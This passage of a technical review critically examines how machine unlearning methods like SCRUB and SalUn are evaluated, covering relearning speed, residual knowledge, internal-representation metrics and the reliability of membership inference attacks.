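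Hsu and colleagues instead counted the epochs of fine-tuning needed to bring the loss on the forget set back to within 5% of the original model's. After half a CIFAR-10 class was removed, the retrained model, which never saw the removed data, took about 17 epochs and NegGrad+ took one. SCRUB had not reached the threshold after 30. Slow relearning rules out the kind of easily recovered memory that NegGrad+ left, but a model that relearns more slowly than the retrained model can still be distinguished from it. This result doesn't contradict the attack on whole classes, which uses a different forget set and requires only 75% accuracy.

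### Slightly altered examples

An unlearned model may respond to a forgotten image as the retrained model does, but still classify near-copies of it more accurately. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge. To measure it, they make many slightly altered copies of the image and divide the unlearned model's accuracy on them by the retrained model's. If the unlearned model gets 60 of 100 copies right and the retrained model gets 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains some information about images close to the forgotten one.

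On CIFAR-10, with changes of about 0.03 in size, Hsu and colleagues found residual knowledge in more than 7% of the forgotten images. They describe the problem as prevalent across existing methods. Methods that use the forget set, such as SCRUB, push the model away from particular images, but that objective doesn't guarantee the same effect on altered copies. Hsu and colleagues' own method raises the loss on altered copies as well.

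They also prove that the two models can disagree on altered inputs even when the unlearning method has a formal (ε, δ) guarantee. They call this disagreement "inevitable", which overstates the result. With ε at 1 and δ at 0.00001, the probability of disagreement that the theorem guarantees is at most about 0.003%. The theorem also assumes that the models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs, and most possible inputs look nothing like photographs.

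The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem, but they need a control. Two models retrained with different seeds will also disagree on some altered images, and the ratio will be above 1 for some of those images. The experiments should measure how much more often the ratio is above 1 with an unlearned model than with a second retrained one.

### Looking inside the network

*RULER* compares models at the penultimate layer, just before the final step that produces the prediction. For each record, it calculates the cosine similarity between the unlearned and retrained models' internal values, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Its main measure, M2, is

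(mean similarity on the forget set) − (median similarity on the retain set).

A negative M2 is meant to show that traces remain. On ten tabular datasets, SCRUB's M2 was −0.0012 when 1% or 5% of the data was removed and −0.0021 when 10% was removed. All three results were statistically significant, although SCRUB had passed the usual output tests on average.

However, subtracting a median from a mean can produce such a gap by itself. Suppose four retained records have a similarity of 0.999 and a fifth has 0.989. Their median is 0.999 and their mean is 0.997. A forget set with the same five values would have an M2 of −0.002. When *RULER* uses the mean for both sets, SCRUB's values become −0.00001, +0.00007 and −0.00061, and only the last is significant.

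The paper defends its use of the median by showing that M2 is close to zero for pairs of retrained models. But those pairs start from different seeds, while the original and retrained models in the main comparison share a seed, so the similarities may be skewed differently. Training in small batches also reversed the sign of M2 for SCRUB and fine-tuning. M2 is therefore weak evidence that either method leaves traces.

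A second measure, M4, needs no retrained model. For each forgotten record, it finds the retained record that is most similar inside the unlearned model. It then ranks that similarity among the similarities between retained records and their own nearest neighbours. A typical retained record would rank at 0.50.

On image datasets with ResNet-18, the original models had ranks close to 0.50, but SCRUB lowered the rank to between 0.11 and 0.37. Inside the network, the forgotten images had become unusually isolated from the retained ones, which parallels SCRUB's conspicuously high errors. In another test, a network learned to classify gender from face photographs, and the forget set held every photograph of certain people. With the smallest forget set, the rank was 0.94 before unlearning and 0.24 after SCRUB. Fine-tuning left the internal structure largely intact, with ranks of at least 0.70 across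 the three forget-set sizes.

A rank of 0.50 isn't necessarily the right target. On the tabular data, the retrained models' ranks were similar to the unlearned models', including on a breast cancer dataset where the rank was about 0.60. In the face test, the nearest retained photograph always shows someone else, so a high rank may mean only that the network represents that person's face as typical. The ranks clearly show that SCRUB changes internal features much more than fine-tuning does, but deciding how much change is right still requires a retrained model.

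### Are membership tests reliable?

Membership tests can be unstable. *RULER* reports that a simple loss attack reached 71% accuracy on SCRUB's model after ten records were removed from a dataset of German credit applicants. The same attack reached 70% on retrained models, which had never seen those records, so the 71% is weak evidence of a leak.

The ten records probably happened to be easy ones with low losses. All ten training seeds used the same records, so averaging over seeds couldn't remove this effect. Running the attack on a retrained model with the same forget set and counting only the difference, which is one point here, corrects for it. Gulati and Wunder's audit of language models includes a similar check by rejecting any comparison that retrained models fail.

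Tests at a low false-positive rate are also noisy. With 200 never-seen images, a rate of 1% allows two false alarms, so the threshold depends on two or three images. RULI's detection rate for SCRUB on vulnerable images in the mixed forget set was 8.5% in a single run and 11.8% on average over ten. Repeated runs reduce the noise, and overall accuracy is a useful check because it uses all the images.

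Different attacks can also give different results for the same method. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* includes a version of LiRA whose shadow models also go through unlearning, and warns that this version becomes unstable if the shadow models' unlearning differs from the real model's. For SCRUB's class forgetting on CIFAR-100, it reached 52.7%, while LiRA with ordinary shadow models reached 64.4%. One attack can miss a trace that another finds, so the lower figure doesn't invalidate the higher one.

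This supports reporting the strongest attack, as Lee and colleagues recommend. In their tests, SalUn looked nearly perfect under the simple loss attack, which was 49.0% accurate on SalUn and 49.3% on retrained models. In a separate set-up, U-LiRA reached 81.6% accuracy on SalUn and 75.5% on plain fine-tuning. But the highest of several noisy scores will be too high by chance, so the chosen attack needs to be run again on new forget sets and new models, including retrained ones.
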